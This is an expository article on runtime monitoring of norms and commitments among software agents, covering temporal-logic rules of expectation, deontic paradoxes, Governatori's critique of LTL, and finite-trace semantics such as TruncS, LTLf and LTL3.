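# Runtime monitoring of norms and commitments by model checking finite traces

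## Why agents are monitored at runtime, and the concepts needed

Runtime monitoring of norms and commitments is a technique for checking whether software agents follow the rules of their interaction. An agent here is a program that makes its own decisions on behalf of a person or an organisation. Another program, the monitor, records what the agents do and compares the record with rules written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order of events.

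The technique takes its rules from research on multi-agent systems and many of its methods from runtime verification, the study of how to check programs as they run. The rules are norms, which bind the members of a society of agents, and commitments, which one agent makes to another. Cranefield and Winikoff combined the two fields in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths* by adapting a model checker, a tool that engineers mostly use to verify designs, to check a record of observed behaviour.

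### Open systems

Monitors are needed in open systems. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system open if its members hide their internal workings, need not share any goal, and behave in ways that nobody can predict. Electronic marketplaces are a standard example. Other researchers call a system open when agents can enter and leave it at any time, which Artikis and Pitt do not require.

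*WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that belong to different users, includes a sealed-bid auction. Each buyer's agent reads its owner's purchase request and budget ledger, submits a bid with a fixed set of fields, and must keep its budget ceiling secret from competitors. If real firms took part in such an auction, the organiser would see the bids and perhaps the messages, but not the agents' code, and every bidder would have a reason to break the rules.

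A monitor can detect violations only if the agents are subject to rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) lists what such rules settle: which actions agents may take, what information they can see, who decides conflicts, and what follows from a violation. Agents that merely encounter each other on the open internet through ad hoc channels share no such rules, so a monitor would have nothing to compare their behaviour with.

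An alternative to runtime monitoring is to check everything before the agents start work. The research programme known as artificial social systems tried something close to this. Its designers fix "social laws" in advance, choosing them so that every agent can reach its acceptable goals as long as all the others obey. Artikis and Pitt object that this approach assumes obedience, which an open system cannot guarantee. Verifying each agent's program would remove the assumption, but the verifier would need access to the program. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) argue similarly in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* that the overall behaviour of software services acting under contracts depends so heavily on the parties that analysing it before execution is "next to impossible".

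A platform that controls the channel can also use regimentation, which means blocking a forbidden action before it takes effect, as when a web shop refuses a customer's second order. Regimentation cannot make the customer perform a required action, such as paying for the first order, so someone still has to monitor whether that action happens.

### What a monitor takes in and reports

Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The trace, or history, is the sequence of states or events recorded so far, and the monitor checks it against a set of rules. In the simplest case the verdict is yes or no, but an unfinished history often supports neither, so many monitors have at least one more value for "undecided".

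A useful monitor computes more than a list of breaches. According to *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026), a specification should let a program work out, while the system runs, the effects of each action and the agents' "normative positions", meaning how they stand under the rules at that moment. In the auction, this would include which buyers may still bid. The paper also calls for the computation to scale to large populations of agents.

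Runtime verification in the strict sense only detects breaches. An institution may respond to a breach by imposing a sanction or lowering the offender's reputation, the two responses that Cranefield and Winikoff mention, but other components or people have to carry them out.

Monitoring systems differ in what monitoring is and why it is done, what is monitored, who monitors, and how. In an open system, a monitor can check only outward behaviour, so it can check a rule that a customer must pay but not a rule that the customer must intend to pay. The monitor may serve a central authority or a single participant, or several monitors may pool their observations. This choice affects how much each monitor sees, and a participant that monitors its own trading partners also has an interest in the result. The main monitoring techniques are model checking, automata and the step-by-step rewriting of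 formulas.

### Norms, commitments and expectations

A norm defines what agents in a society must, must not or may do. Cranefield and Winikoff give the example that an agent must eventually fulfil any request it has accepted. A commitment is narrower. One agent, the debtor, commits to another, the creditor, that something will hold, often once a condition is met. Cranefield and Winikoff's example is a service provider who, once paid, must send the customer a report every week for 52 weeks or until the customer cancels. In the version by Munindar Singh and colleagues that Artikis and Pitt review, a commitment also includes a context group, which settles disputes between the two agents.

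Expectations can also come from other sources. An agent may adopt private rules about how others should treat it, or learn from experience that a supplier delivers on Mondays. *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) includes "The sun will rise each morning" as an expectation, although no agent brings it about.

Cranefield and Winikoff hold that all of these share one base-level semantics. Each is a constraint on how the future should go, and the test for whether it has come true or failed is the same whatever its origin. They differ in how the expectation arises and spreads, how agents handle its fulfilment or violation, and what information is attached to it, such as the names of debtor and creditor. Suppose a monitor checks whether a parcel has arrived by Friday and finds that it hasn't. If a norm required delivery, the institution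 may fine the seller. If the seller had made a commitment, the buyer has a complaint against that seller in particular. If the buyer had only noticed that parcels usually come by Friday, the sensible response is to revise the estimate.

This seems right for the narrow task of detecting fulfilment and violation, and it lets one checking procedure handle every kind of rule. However, Cranefield and Li (2009), in *Monitoring Social Expectations in Second Life*, acknowledge that the rule language has no concepts of obligation and permission. The lack of permission is the more serious omission, because an agent that declines to use a permission has breached nothing, and a constraint on the future cannot express that by itself. The constraint alone also does not record that a creditor may release a debtor from a commitment, which is part of the commitment's lifecycle.

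### States, traces and temporal operators

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the customer places an order". A state is a snapshot that lists which propositions are true, and a trace is a sequence of states. Designers decide what counts as a new state. In a library example by Cranefield and colleagues, each state stands for a day, whereas Cranefield and Li record a new state only when the observed behaviour changes. "The next state" can therefore mean the next day or the next change in behaviour.

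An example trace has four states from one customer's dealings with a merchant. The proposition *o* means "the customer places an order", and *p* means "the customer pays". The customer orders in s1, does neither in s2, pays in s3, and orders again in s4. Temporal operators turn propositions into statements about a trace. In the table, ¬ means "not", and the last column gives the states in which the four-state trace already makes the example true.

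| Operator | Meaning | Example | True in |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds in the next state | X *p*: the customer pays in the next state | s2 |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or in some later state | F *p*: the customer pays now or later | s1, s2, s3 |
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and in every later state | G ¬*o*: the customer places no order from now on | none |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that | ¬*o* U *p*: no order comes before a payment, and a payment does come | s2, s3 |
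| Y φ (previous) | φ held in the previous state | Y *o*: the customer ordered in the previous state | s2 |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ held now or earlier, and φ has held in every state after that | ¬*p* S *o*: the customer has ordered and has not paid since | s1, s2, s4 |

F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails. The past operators Y and S depend only on what the monitor has already recorded, but the future operators can depend on states beyond the end of the trace. In s4, for instance, nobody can yet tell whether F *p* is true. The strong and weak semantics are two conventions for such cases. The strong semantics counts missing states as failure, and the weak semantics counts them as success.

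### The merchant's rule

Cranefield and Winikoff use a simple rule of trade as their main example: a customer who has placed an order must not place another until the order is paid for. In the notation that Cranefield and colleagues introduced later, the rule is

*o* ▷ X(¬*o* U *p*)

A rule of expectation has the form λ ▷ ρ. Whenever the condition λ is true in a state, judged only on the trace up to that state, the constraint ρ becomes an expectation there. For example, a rule can create the expectation that customers who order hold back until they pay, which a customer may then fulfil or violate. If ▷ were logical implication, the rule would assert that these customers do hold back, and a single customer who didn't would make it false.

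Without the X, the constraint would require ¬*o* in the same state where *o* triggers the rule, so any order not paid for on the spot would violate the rule immediately. The U requires ¬*o* only in the states before the payment, so a customer may pay and reorder within one recorded state. It also requires that a payment eventually occur, which the English sentence does not. A customer who never pays and never orders again complies with the English sentence but never fulfils the formula. Even then, no finite trace shows a violation, because the payment might still arrive.

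Three operators describe an expectation's status in the current state: Exp means that it is active, Fulf that it is fulfilled and Viol that it is violated. On the four-state trace, the order in s1 creates an expectation, which is still open in s2. The payment in s3 fulfils it, and the order in s4 creates a new one. If the customer also ordered in s2, that second order would violate the expectation from s1 and create another, which the payment in s3 would fulfil.

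### From model checking to path checking

Model checking usually takes a description of a system and a property written in temporal logic, and determines whether every possible run of the system has the property. The description is typically a finite-state machine with all the moves the system could make. The number of states to explore is often huge, a problem known as state explosion.

For an open system, the first input, the model, is missing. Cranefield and Li note that one cannot assume that the specifications or code of all the participants are available, so the model becomes the sequence of states that a particular observer has recorded. Checking a property against this sequence is called path checking. Given the merchant's and customer's programs, a model checker could determine whether a customer can ever order twice without paying, while a path checker checks whether this customer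 has done so up to now.

Checking a single run usually takes less computation than model checking a whole system. Leucker and Schallhart explain the difference using formal languages, treating a run as a word and a property as the set of words that satisfy it. Model checking determines whether one set of words is contained in another, whereas monitoring determines only whether a single word belongs to a set. When nondeterministic automata describe the sets, the first problem is complete for PSPACE and the second for NLOGSPACE, a strictly smaller class. Markey and Schnoebelen (2003), in *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)*, studied several extended temporal logics and found that path checking "can usually be solved efficiently", even for some paths stored in compressed form.

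Cranefield and Winikoff extended an existing model checker, although a full model checker may seem excessive for this much easier problem and Cranefield had previously written a purpose-built checking algorithm. They preferred this approach because it gave them a well-studied framework and software that other people had already optimised.

When a finite-state design returns to an earlier state, a model checker can show that the system could repeat the loop forever. Leucker and Schallhart point out that this inference fails for a runtime monitor, because a recorded state holds only the few facts that the observer tracks. For example, s1 and s4 look identical in the merchant's trace because each has an order and no payment, but the customer may have run out of money in between.

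### Online and offline monitoring

Online monitoring takes place during the interaction. The monitor adds each new state to the history and checks the status of the active expectations in that state. Speed and memory matter, so a method that searches back through the whole trace at every step is poorly suited. The advantage is that someone can still act on the result, for example by holding back the next shipment.

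Offline monitoring works on a stored log. The report version of *Verifying Social Expectations by Model Checking Truncated Paths* (Cranefield and Winikoff, 2007) describes an agent that submits a trace to an authority as evidence against another agent. The authority will want to know what was expected, fulfilled or violated at every point in the log, not only at its end.

Offline monitoring has a problem that online monitoring does not, because the complete log includes states later than the one being judged. In s1 of the merchant's trace, the formula X(¬*o* U *p*) is true because the payment arrives in s3 and no order comes in between. Standard temporal logic, applied to the whole log, would therefore count the expectation as fulfilled in s1, when it arose, although the merchant could not yet have known that the customer would pay. An offline monitor has to judge each past state as if the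 later ones had not yet happened. It could do this by running an online algorithm over the log one state at a time, but Cranefield and Winikoff doubted that this was always the most natural or the most efficient way, and looked for a definition of fulfilment that itself excludes later states.

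## Writing norms and commitments as temporal rules

Most norms for agents have the same few parts. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, describe a norm as a condition that brings it into force, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline that ends it, and a sanction for breaking it. The first three fit into one rule of expectation λ ▷ ρ, where λ is the condition and ρ combines the required or forbidden behaviour with the deadline. The sanction needs a second rule, whose condition is that someone has broken the first.

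### Patterns for common norms

The table uses one new operator, W ("weak until"). The formula φ W ψ means that φ holds until ψ holds, or forever if ψ never holds. A rule with the condition "true" fires in every state.

| Norm | Rule |
|---|---|
| Prohibition: visitors must not enter the archive (*a*) | true ▷ ¬*a* |
| Temporary prohibition: from the start of rain (*s*) until 15 minutes after it stops (*d*), nobody may park here (*k*) | *s* ▷ ¬*k* W *d* |
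| Maintenance: whoever tests positive (*t*) must stay in quarantine (*q*) until a negative test (*n*) | *t* ▷ *q* W *n* |
| Achievement: whoever borrows a book (*b*) must return it (ρ) before the deadline (δ) | *b* ▷ ¬δ U (ρ ∧ ¬δ) |
| Conditional commitment: if the customer pays (*p*), the merchant will deliver (*g*) | *p* ▷ F *g* |

The rule true ▷ ¬*a* creates a new expectation in every state. The monitor settles each one immediately, so it reports each forbidden entry separately. A designer could instead create one expectation, G ¬*a*, when the visitor arrives. The first entry would violate it, and because a violated expectation does not carry over to the next state, the monitor would not report the second entry.

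In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) distinguishes maintenance obligations, whose content must hold the whole time they are in force, from achievement obligations, whose content must hold at least once in that time. The formula for achievement requires ρ to hold in some state, with the deadline δ absent from that state and all earlier ones. A borrower who returns the book in the same state as the deadline is therefore late. Without the second ¬δ in the formula, that return would be on time. *Governing Governance* (2017) reviews an older notation by Dignum and colleagues for the same kind of duty, O(α < ρ < δ), meaning that once α holds, someone must do ρ before δ.

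*Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018), the source of the parking example, warns that an action taken before a deadline norm came into force can wrongly count as satisfying the norm. For example, a reader who returned the same book last month would be counted as having returned it this time. The form λ ▷ ρ prevents this as long as ρ contains only present and future conditions, because the monitor evaluates ρ from the state in which the rule fires.

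For commitments, though, early performance should often count. Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011), in *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, point out that a conditional commitment does not by itself impose an order, so a merchant may deliver before the customer pays. The rule *p* ▷ F *g* would not count that delivery, but *p* ▷ (F *g* ∨ (true S *g*)) would, since "true S *g*" means that the merchant has delivered now or earlier.

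When order matters, Marengo and colleagues include it in what the debtor promises. Their notation C(x, y, ⊤, *a* before *b*) means that x commits to y, unconditionally, to bring about *a* and then *b*. The corresponding constraint is ¬*b* U (*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ F *b*). They give the example of a surgeon who operates before a physician has made the required referral. An ordering rule alone does not settle who is to blame, but a commitment names the debtor who must ensure the order. They consider this an advantage over expectations, which have no debtor.

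### Why the condition looks back and the constraint looks ahead

The condition λ determines whether anyone is bound now, so the monitor must be able to evaluate it now. Suppose a shop required a deposit from every customer who will later cancel. At the time of the order, neither the shop nor the customer could tell whether the rule applied. Cranefield and colleagues therefore evaluate λ as if the trace ended at the current state, even in a stored log. The constraint ρ must be able to refer to later states, because most duties concern what someone will do next.

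The restriction applies to states, so a condition may still contain future operators. Cranefield's *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems* allows them if the recorded history determines whether the condition is true. For example, Y(*a* ∧ X *b*) contains "next", but it means only that *a* held in the previous state and *b* holds in this one. If the history does not determine whether a condition is true, the rule does not fire.

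### A report every week until the customer cancels

In Cranefield's full version of the weekly-report commitment, the provider quotes an annual fee for market reports and owes the customer the 52 weeks of reports only if the customer pays within a week of the quote.

If each state stands for one week, the rule is

*p* ▷ *r* W (*c* ∨ *e*)

where *p* means that the customer pays at the quoted price, *r* that the provider sends a report, *c* that the customer cancels, and *e* that 52 weeks have passed. The proposition *e* is false in the first three weeks, so the constraint there is just *r* W *c*. In any week, *r* W *c* amounts to *c* ∨ (*r* ∧ X(*r* W *c*)): either the customer cancels, or the provider sends a report and the same requirement applies next week. Applying this three times, with numbers for the weeks, gives

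*c*₁ ∨ (*r*₁ ∧ (*c*₂ ∨ (*r*₂ ∧ (*c*₃ ∨ (*r*₃ ∧ …)))))

Suppose the customer pays in week 1 and the provider sends reports in weeks 1 and 2. If the customer cancels in week 3, the expectation is fulfilled, whether or not a third report arrives. If the provider sends the third report and the customer does not cancel, the expectation continues into week 4. If neither happens, the provider has violated the expectation, and sending two reports in week 4 would not undo the violation.

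A simple deadline cannot express this, because a single event satisfies the formula ¬δ U (ρ ∧ ¬δ), while the number of reports here depends on what the customer later decides. A designer could write 52 separate deadline rules, but a cancellation would then have to switch off the remaining ones.

The formula *r* W *c* has a weakness that matters in practice. After one missed report the expectation is violated and disappears, so the monitor no longer expects any reports, although the customer has paid for the year. The following rule avoids this by moving the memory of the payment into the condition:

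(¬*c* S (*p* ∧ ¬*c*)) ▷ *r*

The monitor requires a report in every week in which the customer has paid and has not since cancelled. A provider who misses week 3 still owes the report for week 4, and the monitor counts each missed report. The condition needs a similar addition to enforce the 52-week limit.

Cranefield's own version attaches clock intervals to the temporal operators and can store the current date in a variable, so states need not be weeks. It expresses "weekly" as a conditional rule that if the provider has not sent a report since the start of the week, it will send one before the week ends. The rule assumes that both agents can observe each payment, report and cancellation at a definite time. Cranefield accepts the sending time of a message as an approximation, reasoning that the intervals in a commitment are usually much longer than clock errors and delivery delays.

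### Rules about other rules

Viol and Fulf can also appear inside a rule, so that the violation or fulfilment of one expectation creates or ends another. This is allowed because a monitor can always evaluate both operators from the recorded states alone. Cranefield and colleagues describe nine uses for such rules.

One of them is a library fine. If ρ is the constraint that the borrower returns the book before the deadline, the rule for the fine is

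Viol(*b*, ρ) ▷ *f*

If the borrower misses the return deadline, the monitor reports a violation, and a fine is expected in the same state. Writing F *f* in place of *f* would give the library time to impose the fine. The second expectation may concern a different agent from the first, as it does here, where the library has to act on the borrower's lateness.

Another use is a probation that ends on fulfilment. Suppose a new member who joins (*j*) is expected to pass a test (*t*), and has only limited access (*l*) until then:

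*j* ▷ *l* W Fulf(*j*, F *t*)

Cranefield and colleagues write this pattern with "true" as the condition, so the rule fires again in every state. Since Fulf holds only in the state where the fulfilment occurs, the restriction would return immediately after the test. A condition that holds only once, such as joining, gives the intended result.

Duties can also form a chain. The rule Fulf(φ, ψ) ▷ ω creates the expectation ω once someone has fulfilled the rule φ ▷ ψ, as when an employee who completes one task well receives a larger one. An agent might also adopt policies for itself, such as putting resources in place as soon as an expectation becomes active, paying bills only on the last possible day, or avoiding violations while the boss is in the office.

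Cranefield and colleagues ran their checker on one of the nine, a policy of fulfilling a rule within a chosen period. In a trace of four states, the rule fired in the second state and was fulfilled in the fourth, but the policy required fulfilment before the fourth. The checker correctly found that the policy was not fulfilled in any state. This confirms that the nested operators behave as defined in a small case, but it doesn't test whether designers can write such rules without mistakes.

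### Duties that arise from a breach

The library fine is a contrary-to-duty rule, which creates a duty when someone breaks another one. Logicians knew that such rules could lead to paradoxes long before anyone built monitors for agents. In Roderick Chisholm's example from 1963, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, but he does not go. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them.

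*On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) explains that standard deontic logic turns such cases into contradictions. This logic adds an operator for "it is obligatory that" to classical logic and rules out conflicting obligations. In the usual formalisation, the duty to go and the duty to announce the visit imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, while his staying at home implies that he ought not to.

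Rules of expectation do not produce this contradiction, because ▷ is not implication. The rule about announcing a visit fires only if Jones goes, and his unfulfilled duty to go does not trigger it. A second rule, with Viol in its condition, covers the case where he stays at home.

In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) discuss a case in which the breach and the new duty occur at the same moment. An agent must not kill, but if it does kill, it must kill gently. Since killing gently is still killing, the same act is both forbidden and obligatory. Their logic allows this conflict only if the agent's behaviour violates one of the two norms. With the rules true ▷ ¬*k* and Viol(true, ¬*k*) ▷ *g*, where *k* is killing and *g* is killing gently, a monitor would report a gentle killing as one violation and one fulfilment in the same state,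 without contradiction.

### Governatori's objection

Governatori argues that linear temporal logic (LTL) may be unsuitable for real norms, because it can misclassify behaviour when permissions and compensations interact. His example is a fictional privacy act based on Australian law:

1. Collecting personal information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C).
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) is a defence against the illegal collection.
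3. Collecting medical information (D) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

An entity without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. However, the entity never had permission to collect personal information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses the medical collection. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that the medical collection was illegal.

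He then writes the act in LTL, using G ¬A for "A is forbidden" and F A for "A is permitted". He adds an operator ⊗ for compensation, where ¬A ⊗ B means that either A never happens, or A happens and B happens then or later.

| Intended norm | Formula | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Without an order, A is forbidden, and B compensates for a breach | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, the entity never does A, or does A and then B |
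| With an order, A is permitted | C → F A | With an order, the entity does A sooner or later |
| If A is forbidden, so is D | G ¬A → G ¬D | If the entity never does A, it never does D |
| If A is permitted, so is D | F A → F D | If the entity does A, it also does D |

The entity's behaviour makes all four formulas true. Destroying the data satisfies the first. The second does not apply because there is no order, and the third does not apply because the entity collected personal information. The fourth holds because the entity also collected medical information. LTL therefore classifies illegal behaviour as compliant.

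Small changes to the example show where the formalisation fails. If the entity collects only medical information, it breaks the third formula and the violation is detected. If it also commits a second offence and compensates only for that one, the violation goes undetected. This happens because G ¬A means that A never happens, whereas the act specifies whether A is forbidden, and something forbidden can still happen. The formulas also classify some lawful behaviour as a violation. An entity that has a court order but never uses it breaks C → F A, and one that lawfully collects personal information but no medical information breaks F A → F D.

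Governatori anticipates and accepts the objection that F is a poor translation of "permitted". But he replies that F A is the natural choice if a prohibition is G ¬A and a permission is the absence of a prohibition, and that LTL has no permissions at all without this translation. He also concedes that the example shows only that one formalisation fails, and does not prove that LTL cannot represent the act.

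### Direct replies and explicit operators

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer him by classifying the behaviour directly in standard LTL. A run violates the act if

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

This means that at some point the entity, without an order, either collects medical information or collects personal information and never destroys it. Two other formulas describe full compliance and "weak" compliance. In weak compliance, the entity compensates for every illegal collection of personal information and collects no medical information without an order. Every run falls into exactly one of the three classes, and the formulas correctly classify Governatori's example as a violation.

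This refutes the claim that LTL cannot separate legal from illegal behaviour in the example, but it does not give LTL a way to express permission. The formulas replace "permitted to collect personal information" with C, the circumstance that creates the permission, and someone first had to work out from the act that the two coincide. Governatori had already dismissed this kind of solution as useless, because people must do the legal reasoning before the logic can be applied, and because we learn nothing by checking a system against formulas derived from it. The second objection has little force against runtime monitoring, since the formulas come from the act and the monitor applies them to behaviour that nobody had seen when they were written. The first is more serious for a large body of law, where permissions depend on one another across many sections and an amendment to one could require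 changes to many formulas.

Neufeld's method reduces this manual work by synthesising LTL specifications from certain normative systems. Governatori still considered temporal logic unsuitable for real norms in 2017 or later, according to his ACSW speaker page, *Professor Guido Governatori*.

The formula for violations also prevents a monitor from ever reporting an uncompensated collection while the trace is growing, because the entity may still destroy the data. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit, and that "destroyed before access" is better expressed as ¬*read* U *destroyed*. The entity violates this version as soon as it reads the data.

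The operators of Cranefield and colleagues make it possible to keep the structure of the act, although their paper is older than the objection and does not discuss it. The three sections become

- ¬C ▷ ¬A
- Viol(¬C, ¬A) ▷ ¬*read* U *destroyed*
- Exp(¬C, ¬A) ▷ ¬D

The last rule fires whenever the prohibition on collecting personal information is in force, whether or not the entity obeys it. G ¬A could not express this difference between a prohibition being in force and being obeyed. In Governatori's example, the monitor reports two violations when the entity collects the data and one fulfilment when it destroys the data. The fulfilment compensates for the first violation only. An entity with a court order has no expectation to violate, and it need not use the order.

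### Metaconstraints

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues take a related approach to business processes in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020). Their monitor assigns each rule one of four verdicts: permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. No continuation of the trace can change a permanent verdict. LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, cannot in general express these verdicts, so they use LDLf, a stronger logic that adds regular expressions. In LDLf, "rule φ is permanently violated" can be written as a formula and used within another rule, which they call a metaconstraint.

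Their example is a ticket office. A customer who pays must accept the terms at some point and must later collect a ticket, but nobody may both collect a ticket and cancel. Three metaconstraints refer to these rules. A customer may not collect the ticket while the rule about accepting the terms is currently violated. If the rules conflict, the ban on combining a ticket with a cancellation takes priority. A customer who breaks that ban must return the ticket.

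In the paper's example, a customer takes five steps. Paying temporarily forbids collecting the ticket, and accepting the terms lifts this restriction for good. The customer then cancels, which creates a conflict because the payment requires the customer to collect a ticket and the cancellation forbids it. Neither rule is permanently violated yet, but no continuation can satisfy both. Collecting the ticket anyway permanently violates the cancellation's ban and starts a duty to return the ticket. The customer permanently satisfies that duty by returning it.

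De Giacomo and colleagues define two forms of compensation. In the simpler form, if φ is permanently violated, the compensating rule ψ need only hold over the whole trace, so an action taken before the breach can count as compensation. The reactive form requires ψ to hold after the breach, which is what people normally mean by making amends.

Even the reactive form handles repeated offences poorly. A permanent violation never ends, so a second breach of the same rule does not start a second compensation. In the privacy act example, destroying data once after the first illegal collection could satisfy the metaconstraint even if the entity collected more data later. By contrast, the rule Viol(¬C, ¬A) ▷ ¬*read* U *destroyed* fires again at each illegal collection. The four verdicts also do not include "permitted", so metaconstraints cover the compensation in Governatori's example, but the designer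 must express the permission in some other way.

### Permission as a separate concept

Soldà and colleagues' logic treats a permission as positive evidence against a prohibition, which differs from having no evidence for one. A duty can therefore apply by default and yield to an explicit permission. In their main example, a person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a negative test, unless explicitly permitted otherwise. A separate rule permits leaving during an emergency. The drafter can add this exception without rewriting the original duty, whereas a designer using only λ ▷ ρ would have to add it to the condition. The logic also has operators for violated and fulfilled obligations, so another rule can require anyone who breaks quarantine to pay a fine by the end of the month.

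Deciding whether a set of formulas in the full logic is satisfiable is EXPSPACE-complete. However, the paper identifies a restricted fragment that covers all its examples and can be translated into LTL formulas of polynomial size. For norms in this fragment, a program could derive the temporal formulas from explicit obligations and permissions, which would answer much of Governatori's complaint that people must do the legal reasoning first. The paper leaves the implementation and its use in monitoring to future work.

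## What an unfinished history can prove

The constraint in a rule of expectation usually concerns states that the monitor has not yet recorded. Standard linear temporal logic gives no direct way to evaluate such a constraint, because it defines every formula as either true or false in each state of an infinite run, and a monitor has only a finite prefix of that run. Researchers have proposed several ways to evaluate a formula on a prefix, which differ in when a monitor can report that an agent has kept or broken a rule.

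An offline monitor has the same problem at every past state of a stored log. It must evaluate each state as if the later ones had not yet happened, so it cuts the log off there and needs an assumption about the states after the cut.

### The strong and weak semantics

Cranefield and Winikoff took their answer from hardware verification. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (2003), by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, deals with simulations of chip designs, which engineers stop after a limited number of steps. Suppose a simulation stops before a required response arrives. If the test was supposed to run until it confirmed the correct output, it has failed. But if a monitor was only checking for protocol errors during some other test, it should not report one, because the response is missing only because the test was too short. Eisner and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to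 get either result without rewriting the formula, for example without replacing U with W for each simulation.

They evaluate the same formula under two sets of clauses. In the table, a "position" may lie beyond the end of the trace, in which case its state is missing.

| Formula | Holds strongly at a position if | Holds weakly at a position if |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | the state exists and *p* is true in it | the state is missing, or *p* is true in it |
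| ¬φ | φ does not hold weakly there | φ does not hold strongly there |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ both hold strongly there | φ and ψ both hold weakly there |
| X φ | φ holds strongly at the next position | φ holds weakly at the next position |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds strongly there or at some later position, and φ holds strongly at every position before that | ψ holds weakly there or at some later position, and φ holds weakly at every position before that |

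At a missing position, therefore, every formula holds weakly and none holds strongly. Since φ holds weakly just past the end of a finite trace, F φ always holds weakly on the trace, and G φ never holds strongly because φ does not hold strongly past the end. Under the weak semantics, U also behaves like W. For example, if the customer has neither ordered nor paid so far, ¬*o* U *p* holds weakly, since the payment could come in the first missing state.

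Negation has to switch between the two semantics. If there is no payment in the last state of a trace, F *p* does not hold strongly there, because there is no evidence of a payment. Without the switch, ¬F *p* would then hold strongly, and the monitor would report from this lack of evidence that the customer will never pay. With the switch, ¬F *p* holds strongly only if F *p* does not hold weakly, and F *p* always holds weakly. So both formulas hold weakly in this state and neither holds strongly.

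### Fulfilment and violation with TruncS

Cranefield and Winikoff use a simplified form of an operator from the same paper. Let M be a trace and Mⁱ the same trace without the states after state i. Then

TruncS φ is true in state i of M if and only if φ holds strongly in state i of Mⁱ.

An active expectation with content φ is fulfilled in a state if TruncS φ is true there, and violated if TruncS ¬φ is true there. By the clause for negation, TruncS ¬φ is true exactly when φ is false under the weak semantics. The expectation therefore stays open unless there is conclusive evidence for φ, which fulfils it, or against φ, which violates it.

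In the merchant's trace, the order in s1 creates the expectation X(¬*o* U *p*). If the trace ends at s1, the next state is missing, so the formula holds weakly but not strongly, and the expectation is open. In s2 the expectation becomes ¬*o* U *p*, and it remains open because nothing happens there. The payment in s3 makes ¬*o* U *p* hold strongly, which fulfils the expectation. If the customer had ordered again in s2 without paying, ¬*o* U *p* would not have held even weakly, and the monitor would have reported a violation in s2.

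The later payment in s3 does not affect the results for s1 and s2, even in a complete log. The drawback is that an offline checker needs the strong and weak values for every possible cut-off point. Cranefield and Winikoff's model checker stores these values in generalised labels.

A monitor that uses TruncS never has to withdraw a verdict. Eisner and colleagues prove that a formula that holds strongly on a trace also holds strongly on every extension of that trace, and that the strong, weak and standard semantics coincide on infinite traces. So once TruncS φ is true, every infinite continuation of the history satisfies φ. The converse does not hold, so the monitor may reach a verdict later than it could, or never reach one.

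### LTLf: treating the trace as complete

LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, assumes that nothing follows the last state. F φ is true if φ holds in some recorded state from the current one on, and G φ is true if φ holds in all such states. X φ is false in the last state because there is no next state. LTLf therefore adds a "weak next" operator, which is true in the last state regardless of the formula it is applied to. Eisner and colleagues call this reading the neutral view, because it requires only as much evidence as a finite trace can reasonably provide. Truth in the strong view implies truth in the neutral view, which implies truth in the weak view.

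De Giacomo and colleagues choose LTLf for business processes because each instance should eventually end. For a closed case, such as a purchase that both parties have completed or abandoned, LTLf gives the right answer. While the interaction is still going on, its answer holds only if the interaction stops now. If a customer has ordered but not yet paid, F *p* is false, although there may be plenty of time left to pay.

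### LTL3: considering every continuation

Another approach treats the history as the beginning of an unknown infinite run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three values for a formula φ after a finite trace u:

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- undecided, in all other cases

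They call the logic LTL3. A trace that makes φ true in this sense is a *good prefix* for φ, and one that makes it false is a *bad prefix*. Their main example has the same form as the merchant's constraint. A C++ program must not start a new thread before it has initialised its global objects, written ¬*spawn* U *init*. A trace is a bad prefix if a thread starts too early and a good prefix if initialisation finishes first. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive. With only two values, the monitor would have to count such an undecided trace as a success or a failure.

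The value of a compound formula in LTL3 is not determined by the values of its parts. Before anything has happened, F *a* and F ¬*a* are both undecided, but F *a* ∨ F ¬*a* is true, because *a* must be either true or false in the first state. F *b* and F ¬*c* are also undecided, and so is F *b* ∨ F ¬*c*. A rule for ∨ that used only the values of the two parts would give both disjunctions the same value, so it would be wrong about one of them. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 cannot have an inductive semantics, which would define the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts.

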